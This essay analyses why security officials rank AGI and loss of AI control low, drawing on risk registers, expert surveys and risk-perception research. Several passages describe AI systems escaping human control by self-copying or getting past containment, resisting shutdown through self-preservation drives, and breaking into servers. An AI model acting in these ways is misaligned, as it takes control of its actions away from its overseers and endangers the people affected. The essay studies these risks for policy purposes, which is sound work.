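In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott called the link between a profession and its work "jurisdiction". A profession claims a problem by classifying it (diagnosis), reasoning about it (inference) and acting on it (treatment). It must also persuade others to accept the claim. Professions compete for problems, and a problem can pass from one profession to another. Abbott traced how responsibility for Americans' personal troubles passed from the clergy to neurologists and then to psychiatrists.

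Dealing with foreign adversaries has long been the job of national security officials. They can work out who carried out an attack, infer what the attacker wants, and respond with sanctions, deterrence or force. Suppose a company in California loses control of a model during a test, and no foreign government was involved. An intelligence officer would have nobody to deter, and only the company's employees could shut the model down. She may think the accident is very serious and still see it as a problem for the company or a regulator.

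If officials rank threats this way, we would expect them to place threats from an enemy above equally dangerous threats that don't involve one. The top two answers in the IST survey, adversarial misuse and disinformation, fit that prediction. Security flaws in AI systems and ceding agency, which tied for third, fit it less well because neither requires an enemy. Still, this profession cares about security flaws largely because enemies exploit them.

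It is often sensible for professionals to rank risks by what their job covers. A health official can put pandemics above war while accepting that war is dangerous, because she knows that a defence ministry is working on it. This approach fails when every office assumes that another office is handling a danger.

### How a risk gets onto the UK's register

The British government uses its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, to decide which office is responsible for each risk. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) and the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describe the method, which has roughly five steps.

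1. Officials consult experts inside and outside government to identify a risk. The department that handles the subject from day to day becomes its owner.
2. The department and its advisers agree on a "reasonable worst-case scenario". This is the worst plausible version of the event, after they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, they assume that half the population falls ill.
3. They set a time window. Accidents and natural hazards get five years. Malicious acts, such as cyberattacks, get two, because malicious threats can change much more quickly.
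4. The department scores the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, the economy and international order.
5. Panels of experts, each with an independent chair, review the result.

The likelihood scores correspond to these probabilities:

| Score | Chance that the scenario occurs within the window |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.2 percent |
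| 2 | 0.2 to 1 percent |
| 3 | 1 to 5 percent |
| 4 | 5 to 25 percent |
| 5 | More than 25 percent |

According to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), central officials send departments a spreadsheet for scoring likelihood and impact only after everyone has agreed on the scenario. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) follows the same order for health risks. A risk therefore goes unscored if nobody can agree on what the event is, or if no department owns the risk and can fill in the spreadsheet.

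### Trying to enter AGI

An official who wanted to add AGI to the register would first have trouble choosing a single scenario. The arrival of AGI is not in itself a harm, and a loss of control can be brief or permanent. The method also excludes highly unlikely extremes.

That instruction probably removes extinction, the outcome that most alarms people who worry about AGI. Most IST respondents put the chance of AI driving humans extinct within 50 years below 1 percent. Spread evenly, that is less than

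1 percent × 5/50 = 0.1 percent

over five years, which would earn the lowest likelihood score even if the scenario were allowed in.

The impact scale would not make up for this, because it stops at 5. The UK Government already gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen the top score, and a disaster that killed everyone would get the same 5. The case for worrying about AGI often depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, but the scale can't distinguish between disasters that reach the top score.

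The time window is a problem for AGI but less of one for loss of control. A five-year window that opened in July 2026 closes in July 2031, before the IST respondents' median date for AGI of 2032. A two-year window closes well before it. But current systems can also escape human control, and the respondents' median estimate for that was 33 percent within ten years. If the chance is the same every year, the chance over five years is

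1 − √(1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percent. Over two years it is about 8 percent. Both figures fall in the band for a likelihood score of 4, the same score that the UK Government gives the pandemic. If the danger grows as systems improve, the early years carry less of it and the score might be lower. Still, a short window alone would not keep loss of control off a register whose owners shared the IST respondents' views.

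It is also unclear which window to use. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers on its own, there is no human attacker, so the event looks like an accident, which gets a five-year window. But the government gives malicious threats only two years because they change quickly, and AI changes quickly too.

It is similarly unclear who would own the risk. According to the Cabinet Office, the 2023 edition of the register sorted its risks into nine themes, including cyber, state threats, and accidents and systems failures. An AGI that a foreign power stole would belong under a different theme from one that escaped from a British laboratory. For "whole-system" risks, which affect everything at once, the UK Government told the Covid-19 Inquiry that the Cabinet Office now co-leads with the lead department. For a national power outage, that is the energy ministry. AGI could fit this arrangement,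 but somebody would first have to define the emergency.

### Where the British government puts AI

The government treats AI, like climate change, as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life. The register gives its standard scores only to acute risks, which are sudden events with a beginning and an end, such as floods and terrorist attacks.

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. It gives none of them a probability, on the grounds that such estimates work less well for systemic, enduring problems. Its entry on AI is about the most capable systems but does not mention AGI or loss of control. The entry discusses biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, help for people designing biological weapons, and job losses, and it mentions that AI progress could outpace safety measures. The long-term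 uncertainties it describes are unemployment and an arms race between countries.

In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not promise that it would. He pointed to the chronic risks analysis and added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. In March, another minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied to a related question in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He acknowledged that many experts take the possibility of losing control seriously and described research at the government's AI Security Institute.

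The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) appeared on 14 July, a week before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In the accompanying guide, the government counts 95 risks, including eight scenarios linked to others. The new entries it describes include attacks on data centres and other data infrastructure, a large failure of digital systems, and interference in democracy, but not loss of control of AI. AI appears mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, for example by speeding up cyberattacks and letting less skilled attackers carry them out.

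The government has therefore given loss of control an owner, but outside the main list. A local emergency planner who works from the national register will come across AI as a reason to worry about hackers. The technology department's staff have a different list, and on theirs, losing control of AI is an entry. Two officials could give different rankings simply because they use different registers. (The public register also leaves out some highly sensitive matters, so the classified version may contain more.)

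Ceding agency fits the chronic category quite well, because an emergency planner could not name the day it happened. A sudden loss of control fits poorly, because it could be a discrete event that needs an immediate response. An AI agent breaking into a company's servers, for example, would be much like the cyberattacks that already have entries. The government could write a scenario for such an event without taking a view on when AGI will arrive.

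As a partial remedy, the owners of acute risks must show at each update how chronic risks, including AI, affect their entries. This should stop departments from ignoring AI, but it also spreads the effects of AI across the register, where nobody sees the total in one place. The IST list of threats had the same problem with overlapping categories.

### What happened when experts scored loss of control

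Australia has no national risk assessment. In August 2025, Greg Sadler and colleagues at Good Ancestors, a charity that works on long-term risks, published the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, which applied the UK method to AI in Australia. Its definition of loss of control required a system to escape human control by means such as copying itself, improving its own abilities or getting past containment. Unlike the UK's main register, the study gave experts a description of the threat, a five-year window and a scale.

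*Horizon 2* (2025), Good Ancestors' submission to the Australian government, and The Strategist give the 64 experts' answers on the two threats that matter most here. The UK scores in the table come from applying the UK bands to the Australian answers.

| | Access to dangerous capabilities | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least moderate harm within five years | 40 to 50 percent | 10 to 20 percent |
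| Equivalent UK likelihood score | 5 | 4 |
| Typical severity if it happens | 201 to 1,000 deaths, or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage | More than 1,000 deaths, or more than $20 billion in damage |
| Equivalent UK impact score | 4 | 5 |

Loss of control had the highest severity of the five threats. More than 93 percent of the experts also considered Australia's measures against it inadequate, a larger share than for any other threat. Yet their top policy priority was access to dangerous capabilities, which covers people using AI to carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Multiplying likelihood by impact would give both threats a score of 20. The UK plots likelihood and impact on a grid instead of multiplying them, so its method does not determine which threat should come first.

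This result counts against the idea that loss of control ranks low only because risk registers have no entry for it. It was included here and scored very high, but dangerous capabilities, the threat closest to adversarial misuse, still ranked first. This is possibly because the experts thought dangerous capabilities were about three times as likely as loss of control to cause harm within five years.

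The Strategist reported that loss of control is comparable to pandemics in likelihood and consequence by the UK's standards. That is true of the 2026 scores, since the unknown pathogen also has a 4 for likelihood and a 5 for impact. But the likelihoods measure different things, because British departments estimate the chance of the reasonable worst case, while the Australian experts estimated the chance of any harm above the "moderate" threshold, which begins at ten deaths, and rated severity separately. If half of the harmful events were catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe would be 5 to 10 percent, which still scores 4, but if a fifth were, it would be 2 to 4 percent and the score would drop to 3.

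The top impact band has no upper limit, so the comparison is also a poor measure of how large each disaster would be. An AI disaster that killed 2,000 Australians would score the same as a pandemic that killed 200,000.

Civil servants scored the pandemic, but the Australian scores came from experts surveyed by a charity that campaigns for an AI law. The charity also wrote the descriptions of the threats. People who agree to assess the dangers of AI for such a group may be more worried than the average official. Their answers show that the method can be used to score loss of control, but a government department might have scored it lower.

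In Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release about the study, Sadler said nobody disputes that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices, or that the aviation authority should handle AI in aircraft. But for the risks of general-purpose AI, he said, the experts found that "no one is in charge". AGI would be the most general-purpose AI of all, so a government that assigns AI to regulators by industry would have the most trouble deciding which one should handle it.

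### Two years or ten

How high AI ranks among global risks can depend on the time period people are asked about. For the *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked leaders and experts to judge the severity of global risks over the next two years and the next ten. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten. The same people answered both questions, so their professions can't explain the difference.

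This supports the view that short planning windows lead people to rank AI lower. It does not show that the respondents were thinking of AGI, because the category covers every kind of harm from AI, including lost jobs. A low rank over two years can also be reasonable if most of the harm will come later.

The IST respondents' forecasts of losing control covered ten years. If they chose their top three threats with only the next few years in mind, the shorter horizon would explain some of the contrast between the two answers. An official who spends two or three years in a post might well think that way. But ceding agency, which is gradual, tied for third, so at least some respondents were looking further ahead.

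### Who experts think should act

In the Delphi study, experts rated 24 AI risks and judged who was responsible for dealing with them. According to MIT's summary, responsibility covered whether an actor ought to take the lead on a risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how far it causes the harm. The experts assigned most responsibility to the companies that develop general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users of AI and the general public the most vulnerable.

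Elsewhere, the study includes the armed forces in the national security sector, which the experts placed among the three most vulnerable. A military planner could read these results as confirming that her job is to defend against AI's dangers, while developers and regulators prevent them. She would then have good reason to give weapons and cyberattacks top priority.

These results are no excuse for governments, though. Most IST respondents serve or have served in one, and some wrote policy. If the experts hold "government" responsible for misaligned AI, an official in the State Department can't tell whether they mean her, because the category is so broad. Saeri and colleagues warn that even a well-understood risk can persist when responsibility is diffuse, or when the people responsible cannot do much about it.

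Developers are the other group the experts named, and some of them also pass risks on to others. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers who build AI agents for users. Each developer ranked five risks, drawn at random from those they had rated relevant to their product, and explained the order. They gave priority to risks that threatened the agent's performance, reliability, adoption by customers or compliance with the law, and paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses.

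Fifteen of the 35 described having limited responsibility for risks that came from another team's components or fell outside their own role. One said, "I'm the tech guy," and thought that a failure he could not prevent was "basically the organization's responsibility". Another put off dealing with the risk that an agent might exploit its users' trust because it belonged much later in the product's schedule. This roughly fits the remit explanation, that people rank a risk by whether handling it is their job and whether it needs handling now.

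Lee and colleagues found that developers often gave higher priority to risks that were poorly understood. One prioritized leaks of confidential data because nobody fully understood how to prevent them, while others ranked a risk lower once they had an easy fix. A lack of good remedies therefore cannot by itself explain why AGI ranks low. Whether people think a problem is their responsibility seems to matter more.

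The interviews come from one company and concern ordinary business products, such as customer support agents. AGI was not on the list of risks, and developers could rank only those that seemed relevant to their product. The study shows how a job's responsibilities narrow the risks that people consider, but not how these developers would rank AGI against misuse if asked about the world in general.

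### What the Pentagon tells its staff

An institution can also tell its employees which risk to put first. The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy thus ranks the risk that a system will pursue goals its makers did not intend below the risk of adopting AI too slowly. For an armed force, the danger of being slow is that an adversary gets ahead.

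In a June memorandum, the president ordered the Pentagon to introduce the most advanced models faster and to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons. An official who follows these instructions will spend much of the working day dealing with delays and very little on misalignment. Many IST respondents had worked in the Department of Defense, and the strategy was more than three months old when the survey opened.

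The respondents' views differed in part from the official line, however. In their foreword to the report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that respondents preferred a balance between speed and safety that leaned towards caution. Seventy percent supported a ban on autonomous military action, and 96 percent said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Many of them no longer work for the government, and current officials, who have to carry out the strategy, might have answered differently.

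The Pentagon's sentence and the ranking could also both come from the same beliefs. People who already think China is the greater danger would write such a strategy, and they would rank adversarial misuse first even if the strategy didn't exist.

### Where the explanation falls short

Respondents chose ceding agency as often as security flaws in AI systems, although no foreign enemy causes it and no department is in charge of stopping it. This is a problem for the remit explanation. Perhaps respondents have watched colleagues hand over work to AI and see this as a problem inside their own offices. The explanation would then still hold, but only if "remit" included anything a respondent has noticed at work.

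Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that respondents were also clear that no institution has a mechanism for acting on a warning sign of loss of control. Asked whether operators could detect an agent that had exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour, 26 percent thought this difficult or impossible, and 48 percent said it depended entirely on how people had set up the system. In their written answers, some complained that their community was neglecting misaligned AI. The respondents were evidently able to think beyond their own remits, since they could identify a risk that no institution was responsible for.

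Most respondents dealt with AI risk in their jobs before they answered the questionnaire, though their remit may cover only some of those risks, such as what adversaries do with AI.

People in other professions rank the risks similarly, even though their jobs don't carry the same responsibilities. In University College London's survey, AI researchers also named malicious use most often, though monitoring foreign adversaries isn't their job. If anything, misaligned AI is closer to their field than to a diplomat's. Most of the experts in the Australian study had no ministry's interests to defend either.

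AI safety leaders are much more worried about catastrophe than security officials are. This is consistent with the remit explanation, but people in both groups may have had their worries before they chose their careers. Someone who fears hostile states, for example, is more likely to join the Pentagon. A link between people's jobs and how they rank risks would therefore not show whether the job or the worry came first.

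### How to test it

Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of officials the same scenario, in which an AI system escapes human control and disables part of the power grid. One group would read that an American company had built the system, and the other that a Chinese company had. Both would then rank the event against the same list of threats. If the Chinese version ranked much higher, that would suggest that the priority officials give a danger depends heavily on whether an adversary is involved.

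A second comparison could ask some respondents for the top threats to US national security, others for the top threats to the American people, and others for the threats their own office should act on. If more respondents named loss of control when asked about the American people, the original wording had led some to leave it out. A third comparison could ask about threats over two years or over ten, since people may leave out a danger because it seems distant rather than because they consider it someone else's responsibility.

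IST's sample would be too small to compare two groups reliably. If IST had split its 111 respondents into two groups, and about 39 percent chose an option overall, the shares in the two groups could differ by 18 percentage points by chance. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 400 people in each group, and IST sent only 350 invitations.

Asking each person to rank threats twice would require far fewer people. An official could first rank the threats to the country and then the ones her office should handle, with half the sample answering in the opposite order. If she ranked loss of control second for the country but left it off her office's list, that would be direct evidence that her office's remit affects the priority she gives it. If she left it off both lists, the remit would probably not be the reason she omitted it.

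## Do dread and a sense of control explain the low ranking?

Dread and a sense of control probably explain only a small part of the low ranking. AGI has most of the features that make people dread a hazard, but so does an engineered virus, which falls under adversarial misuse, the threat IST respondents chose most often. IST also asked 42 respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits, and none was highly confident. Their answers fit better with a belief that people would survive most losses of control than with a sense of control.

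### How psychologists measured dread

In the 1970s, many engineers and officials could not understand why people feared nuclear power more than cars, even though cars killed tens of thousands of Americans a year and nuclear power had killed very few. To find out why, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses about 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, surgery, handguns and nuclear power (*How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, 1978).

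The researchers asked people to judge how risky each item was and to rate it on nine seven-point scales. The scales included whether people take the risk voluntarily, how new it is, how well science understands it, whether those exposed can control it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. This became known as the psychometric approach because it treats perceived risk as something researchers can measure with rating scales.

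Many of the ratings rose and fell together. People who thought a hazard could kill many at once, for instance, also tended to dread it. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that could produce such a pattern. With two dimensions, *D* and *U*, a hazard's average rating on a given scale is roughly

rating ≈ *a* × *D* + *b* × *U*,

where *D* and *U* are the hazard's positions on the two dimensions, and *a* and *b* (the loadings) show how strongly that scale reflects each one. The analysis finds the values that best reproduce the correlations among the ratings. Researchers then name each dimension after the scales with the largest loadings, so the names are interpretations.

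Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) described the results for a larger set of 81 hazards. The first dimension, "dread risk", combined a lack of control, feelings of dread, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and an unfair split of risks and benefits. The second, "unknown risk", covered hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce its risk.

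Dread in this research therefore includes uncontrollability. Someone who becomes convinced that operators can always switch off an AI system should dread it less, even if they still think it is just as capable.

Slovic and colleagues also compared the public with fifteen experts in risk assessment. League members and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' judgements closely followed estimates of each hazard's annual deaths. An official who judged threats by annual deaths would rank AGI near the bottom, because it has killed nobody. But IST respondents ranked adversarial misuse first, even though nobody has died from an AI-designed pathogen either.

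### What Sjöberg disputed

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that dread and novelty explain much less than Slovic's results suggest. Slovic analysed average ratings for each hazard. Averaging removes most of the differences between people, so the remaining pattern looks very regular. When Sjöberg looked at individuals, the standard dimensions accounted for only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in how risky they thought a hazard was. The predictions improved when he included people's belief that a technology interferes with nature.

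He also doubted that dread causes people to see a hazard as risky. Saying that one dreads nuclear waste is close to calling it dangerous, so ratings of dread and risk would rise together even if neither caused the other. The same problem would affect any survey that tried to explain low concern about AGI by low dread of it.

Sjöberg also objected to the comparison with experts. In *The Allegedly Simple Structure of Experts' Risk Perception* (2002), he pointed out that a widely repeated claim about how experts think came from a study of fifteen people, who had judged many hazards outside their own fields. His own research suggested that experts often give lower ratings to the risks they work with, but that much the same considerations influence their ratings and the public's. If he is right, we can't assume that national security professionals are immune to dread just because they are professionals.

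### Experts and the public on AI

In recent comparisons, AI experts are generally less worried about AI than the public is. For *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, in areas from health care to warfare. The experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. This resembles a milder form of the gap between expecting AGI soon and giving its risks low priority.

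The Pew Research Center found a similar difference in its 2024 surveys. Fifty-one percent of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of AI experts. Neither study measured dread in Slovic's sense, and both covered AI in general, so they don't show where AGI or loss of control would fall on his map.

The difference between experts and the public largely disappears when the question is about extinction. Mandel (2023) compared several sets of published forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*. In a forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and 912 college graduates put it at 2 percent. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear technology at 0.55 percent. Superforecasters,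 people who have predicted shorter-term events very well, gave much lower estimates for both, 0.38 percent for AI and 0.074 percent for nuclear technology. By the experts' estimates and by the superforecasters', AI is slightly more than five times as likely as nuclear technology to cause extinction.

Mandel concluded that experts and laypeople agree that AGI is the greatest existential risk, although the public has tended to rank the risk of a nuclear disaster much higher than experts do. He said the reason for this agreement is unclear. His evidence is limited because we cannot tell how people feel about extinction from the probability they assign to it, and forecasts from 2023 are old for this field.

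Some of the numbers are also rough. In July 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would have a 41 percent chance of being due to AI, 33 percent to nuclear war, 27 percent to biotechnology, 5 percent to climate change or geoengineering and 3 percent to nanotechnology. These figures add up to 109 percent, which is too high if each catastrophe has only one cause. Different numbers of people answered each question, and they did not have to make their answers consistent.

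### Would dread produce IST's ranking?

AGI should score high on both of Slovic's dimensions, unknown risk and dread risk. It is new, poorly understood and impossible to observe in advance, and the scenarios that alarm people are fatal, involuntary and hard to stop. If dread decided the ranking, a sudden loss of control over AGI should rank high.

But an engineered virus would arouse at least as much dread as AGI. It could kill on a huge scale, its victims would not have chosen the risk, and whoever released it could not call it back. Respondents who chose the most dreadful item on IST's list might therefore easily have chosen adversarial misuse, so AGI could rank below it even if they dreaded AGI too.

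Dread doesn't seem to explain the ranking of the threats below adversarial misuse. Disinformation, which came second, rarely kills anyone directly. Security flaws are a familiar technical problem, and ceding agency happens too gradually to resemble a disaster. Respondents who chose these threats presumably judged them by their likelihood or by the damage they could do to institutions.

The respondents also don't seem indifferent to catastrophe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35 percent, set the limit below 1 percent. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit, while 12 percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. Most of those who gave both a limit and an estimate of the actual risk put the risk at or above their limit. Slovic would expect people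 to want strict limits on a hazard they dread, although someone could reach the same answer without dread by multiplying a small probability by ten million deaths.

### Two reasons professionals might stay calm

Professionals might feel little dread of AGI because it is abstract, or because they are used to using AI every day. Alternatively, they might expect people to keep AGI under control. Those who expect control to fail would still be calm under the first explanation, but not under the second.

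If AGI seems too abstract to fear, a vivid description should make people more worried. Severin Field tested something close to this in his survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts: a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a summary of the fears about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about other technologies, or, for comparison, a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

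Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Their average concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and very different texts had similar effects. The dramatic scenario should have made AGI seem closer as well as more vivid, so the result does not support the idea that psychological distance (the feeling that an event is remote from one's own life) keeps experts calm.

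It does not refute the idea either. Only 87 people continued into the final third of the survey, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, comparing the final answers of two groups would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, and few articles change an expert's mind that much in five minutes.

Another theory is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so concern about deepfakes or cyberattacks leaves less room for concern about AGI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed 10,800 participants headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms.

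That is a problem for the limited-capacity theory, because the new worry did not displace the old ones. But Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether fear of extinction crowds out fear of present harms. To explain the IST ranking, fear of present harms would have to crowd out fear of extinction. Although the participants in their study were ordinary members of the public, their order of concerns resembled that of the professionals, with much more concern about immediate harms than existential ones.

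Using AI does not seem to reassure people much. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, half of Americans say they are worried about AI, and so do 48 percent of those who use it daily. Most IST respondents use AI tools at least several times a week. If practitioners resemble the public in this respect, using AI would not have made them much less worried. The Rutgers question was about AI in general, though, and people can worry about chatbots in schools without thinking about AGI.

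### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field's survey is more informative about the second hypothesis because he asked experts whether they thought AI could be controlled. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He received 111 responses, coincidentally the same number as IST. The respondents, mostly academic researchers, rated their agreement with nine statements.

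| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 percent |
| Advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51 percent |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43 percent |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42 percent |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37 percent |
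| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35 percent |

Field found that some of these beliefs tended to occur together and described two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that operators could turn them off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and took catastrophic risks more seriously.

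Some experts, however, held views from both camps. Field linked two beliefs in his diagram if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is low enough for many people to have mixed views. At least 20 percent of respondents (43 + 77 − 100) agreed both that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, assuming that everyone rated both statements. These experts would probably say that AGI deserves some attention but not first place, much like the typical IST respondent.

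The experts also differed in how much they knew about AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Sixty-three percent of respondents had at most heard of it, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. The abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had ever heard of it, which is too low. Fifty-eight percent were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

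Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were less confident that people could control AI. Only 15 percent of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 percent thought that future systems would be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

These results do not show that reading about safety makes experts worry, since worry could also lead them to read about it. Some respondents also learned the concepts because of their jobs. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship on AI risk, which would attract people who were knowledgeable and concerned. Including them strengthens the correlation even if knowledge has no effect on anyone's views.

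The samples are also small. At most about 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15 percent of them who trusted the off switch were about four people. Field's average scores for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

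The reading experiment is a better test of cause because participants were randomly assigned what to read. It found no clear effect, but a few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind. Overall, the results show that trust in control and low concern often go together among AI experts. They don't show which comes first, or whether national security professionals think the same way.

### Could operators regain control?

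IST's question about regaining control comes closer to directly testing professionals' trust in control. It was about an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace, and it appeared in an optional section on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Highly confident | 0 percent |
| Somewhat confident | 28 percent |
| It depends entirely on implementation | 48 percent |
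| Not confident, or it may be impossible | 26 percent |

The shares add up to 102 percent, probably because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues rounded some answers separately before combining them.

None of these specialists was highly confident about regaining control of an AI system in cyberspace, and those who were somewhat confident barely outnumbered those who were not confident or thought it might be impossible. Some should have been highly confident if professionals ranked loss of control low because they were sure they could reverse it. The question wasn't specifically about AGI, but it would be strange to be more confident about regaining control of a more capable system.

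The 48 percent who answered "it depends on implementation" are harder to interpret. A security engineer might give that answer because she knows how to build a system that operators can stop, with separate credentials, limited network access and a way to cut the power. She would regard a loss of control as a preventable engineering failure. A colleague might give the same answer because he has watched companies skip these precautions for years. He would agree that such a system can be built but expect many more failures.

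Between 28 and 76 percent of the group could therefore believe that control is achievable, depending on how many "depends" answers came from people like the engineer. These answers do not fit the strong version of the hypothesis, that professionals feel secure because the danger is under control. A weaker version remains plausible, in which they see loss of control as a preventable failure and give priority to enemies, who will keep looking for ways around any defence.

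Answers from the full sample also fit the weaker version. Respondents rated ways of reducing catastrophic AI risks from 1 ("not effective") to 5 ("highly effective"). Seventy-four percent gave model testing and evaluation a 4 or 5, and 69 percent did the same for technical safeguards. (The report's summary of the section gives 79 and 74 percent.) Most respondents therefore thought good precautions would work.

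They had much less confidence in the institutions that would have to take those precautions. Fifty-nine percent named the speed of response as one of the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, and 48 percent named legal and regulatory frameworks. Several wrote that control felt less assured than it had a few months earlier. A professional who believes safeguards work but her government is too slow to adopt them has little reason to feel in control. She might still rank other threats higher because she thinks they are more likely or more urgent.

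This is a small, self-selected group, and IST did not publish their rankings separately. The hypothesis would gain strong support if those who were somewhat confident ranked AGI-related threats low and those who were not confident ranked them high. If both groups ranked them low, perceived control would explain very little.

### Losing control without a catastrophe

The respondents may also rank these risks low because they expect many losses of control to be limited or recoverable. Their median forecast for loss of control was 33 percent, but most put the chance of catastrophe under 5 percent.

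Comparing a median with a share of respondents can be misleading, because the people who gave high figures on one question might have given high figures on the other. At least half the sample gave loss of control a probability of 33 percent or more, however, and 74 percent put the chance of catastrophe below 10 percent. If the same people answered both questions, at least

50 + 74 − 100 = 24 percent

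thought that loss of control was fairly likely and that catastrophe was unlikely. Using a limit of 5 percent for catastrophe, the minimum is 10 percent. Some respondents must therefore have expected losses of control that would kill far fewer than 10 million people.

Respondents could have been thinking of brief incidents only if they read the question in its looser sense. If they saw the stricter wording on the web page by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, which adds "with no way to regain it", their 33 percent would refer to permanent losses.

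A permanent loss can still be limited. The computer worm Conficker began spreading in 2008, and security researchers were still finding it on neglected machines more than a decade later. An AI program that copied itself from server to server might be just as hard to eradicate and cost a lot of money without killing anyone. Respondents who work in cybersecurity would find this easy to imagine.

People could also lose control gradually and permanently, which respondents could choose in the ranking as ceding agency. An intelligence office that has left its analysis to AI for fifteen years may have nobody left who can do the work, and no practical way to take it back. This example fits the stricter wording well.

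*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), treats loss of control as a matter of degree. Their organisation, Apollo Research, studies the risks of advanced AI. It notes that the term now appears in a California law and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although policymakers have no shared understanding of what it "concretely denotes". According to IST's foreword, its own respondents also did not agree on what form a loss of control would take.

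The way IST asked the questions may also have somewhat widened the gap between the probabilities for loss of control and catastrophe. Respondents seem to have given their own probability for loss of control, but for catastrophe they picked from a list of ranges, the lowest of which were "below 1 percent" and "1 to under 5 percent". Ranges this narrow at the low end can suggest that small answers are normal.

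Professionals' belief that most losses would be survivable explains why they rank the risks low, even if they are not calm by temperament or confident in their controls. That belief may or may not be correct.

### What the public said in September 2026

Americans sounded much more alarmed in polls a few weeks after the IST survey was published. Public First polled 2,064 US adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Forty-eight percent wanted to pause development, and 31 percent wanted it to continue.

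CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which is close to the classic fear about AGI. They want to slow AI development but not stop it.

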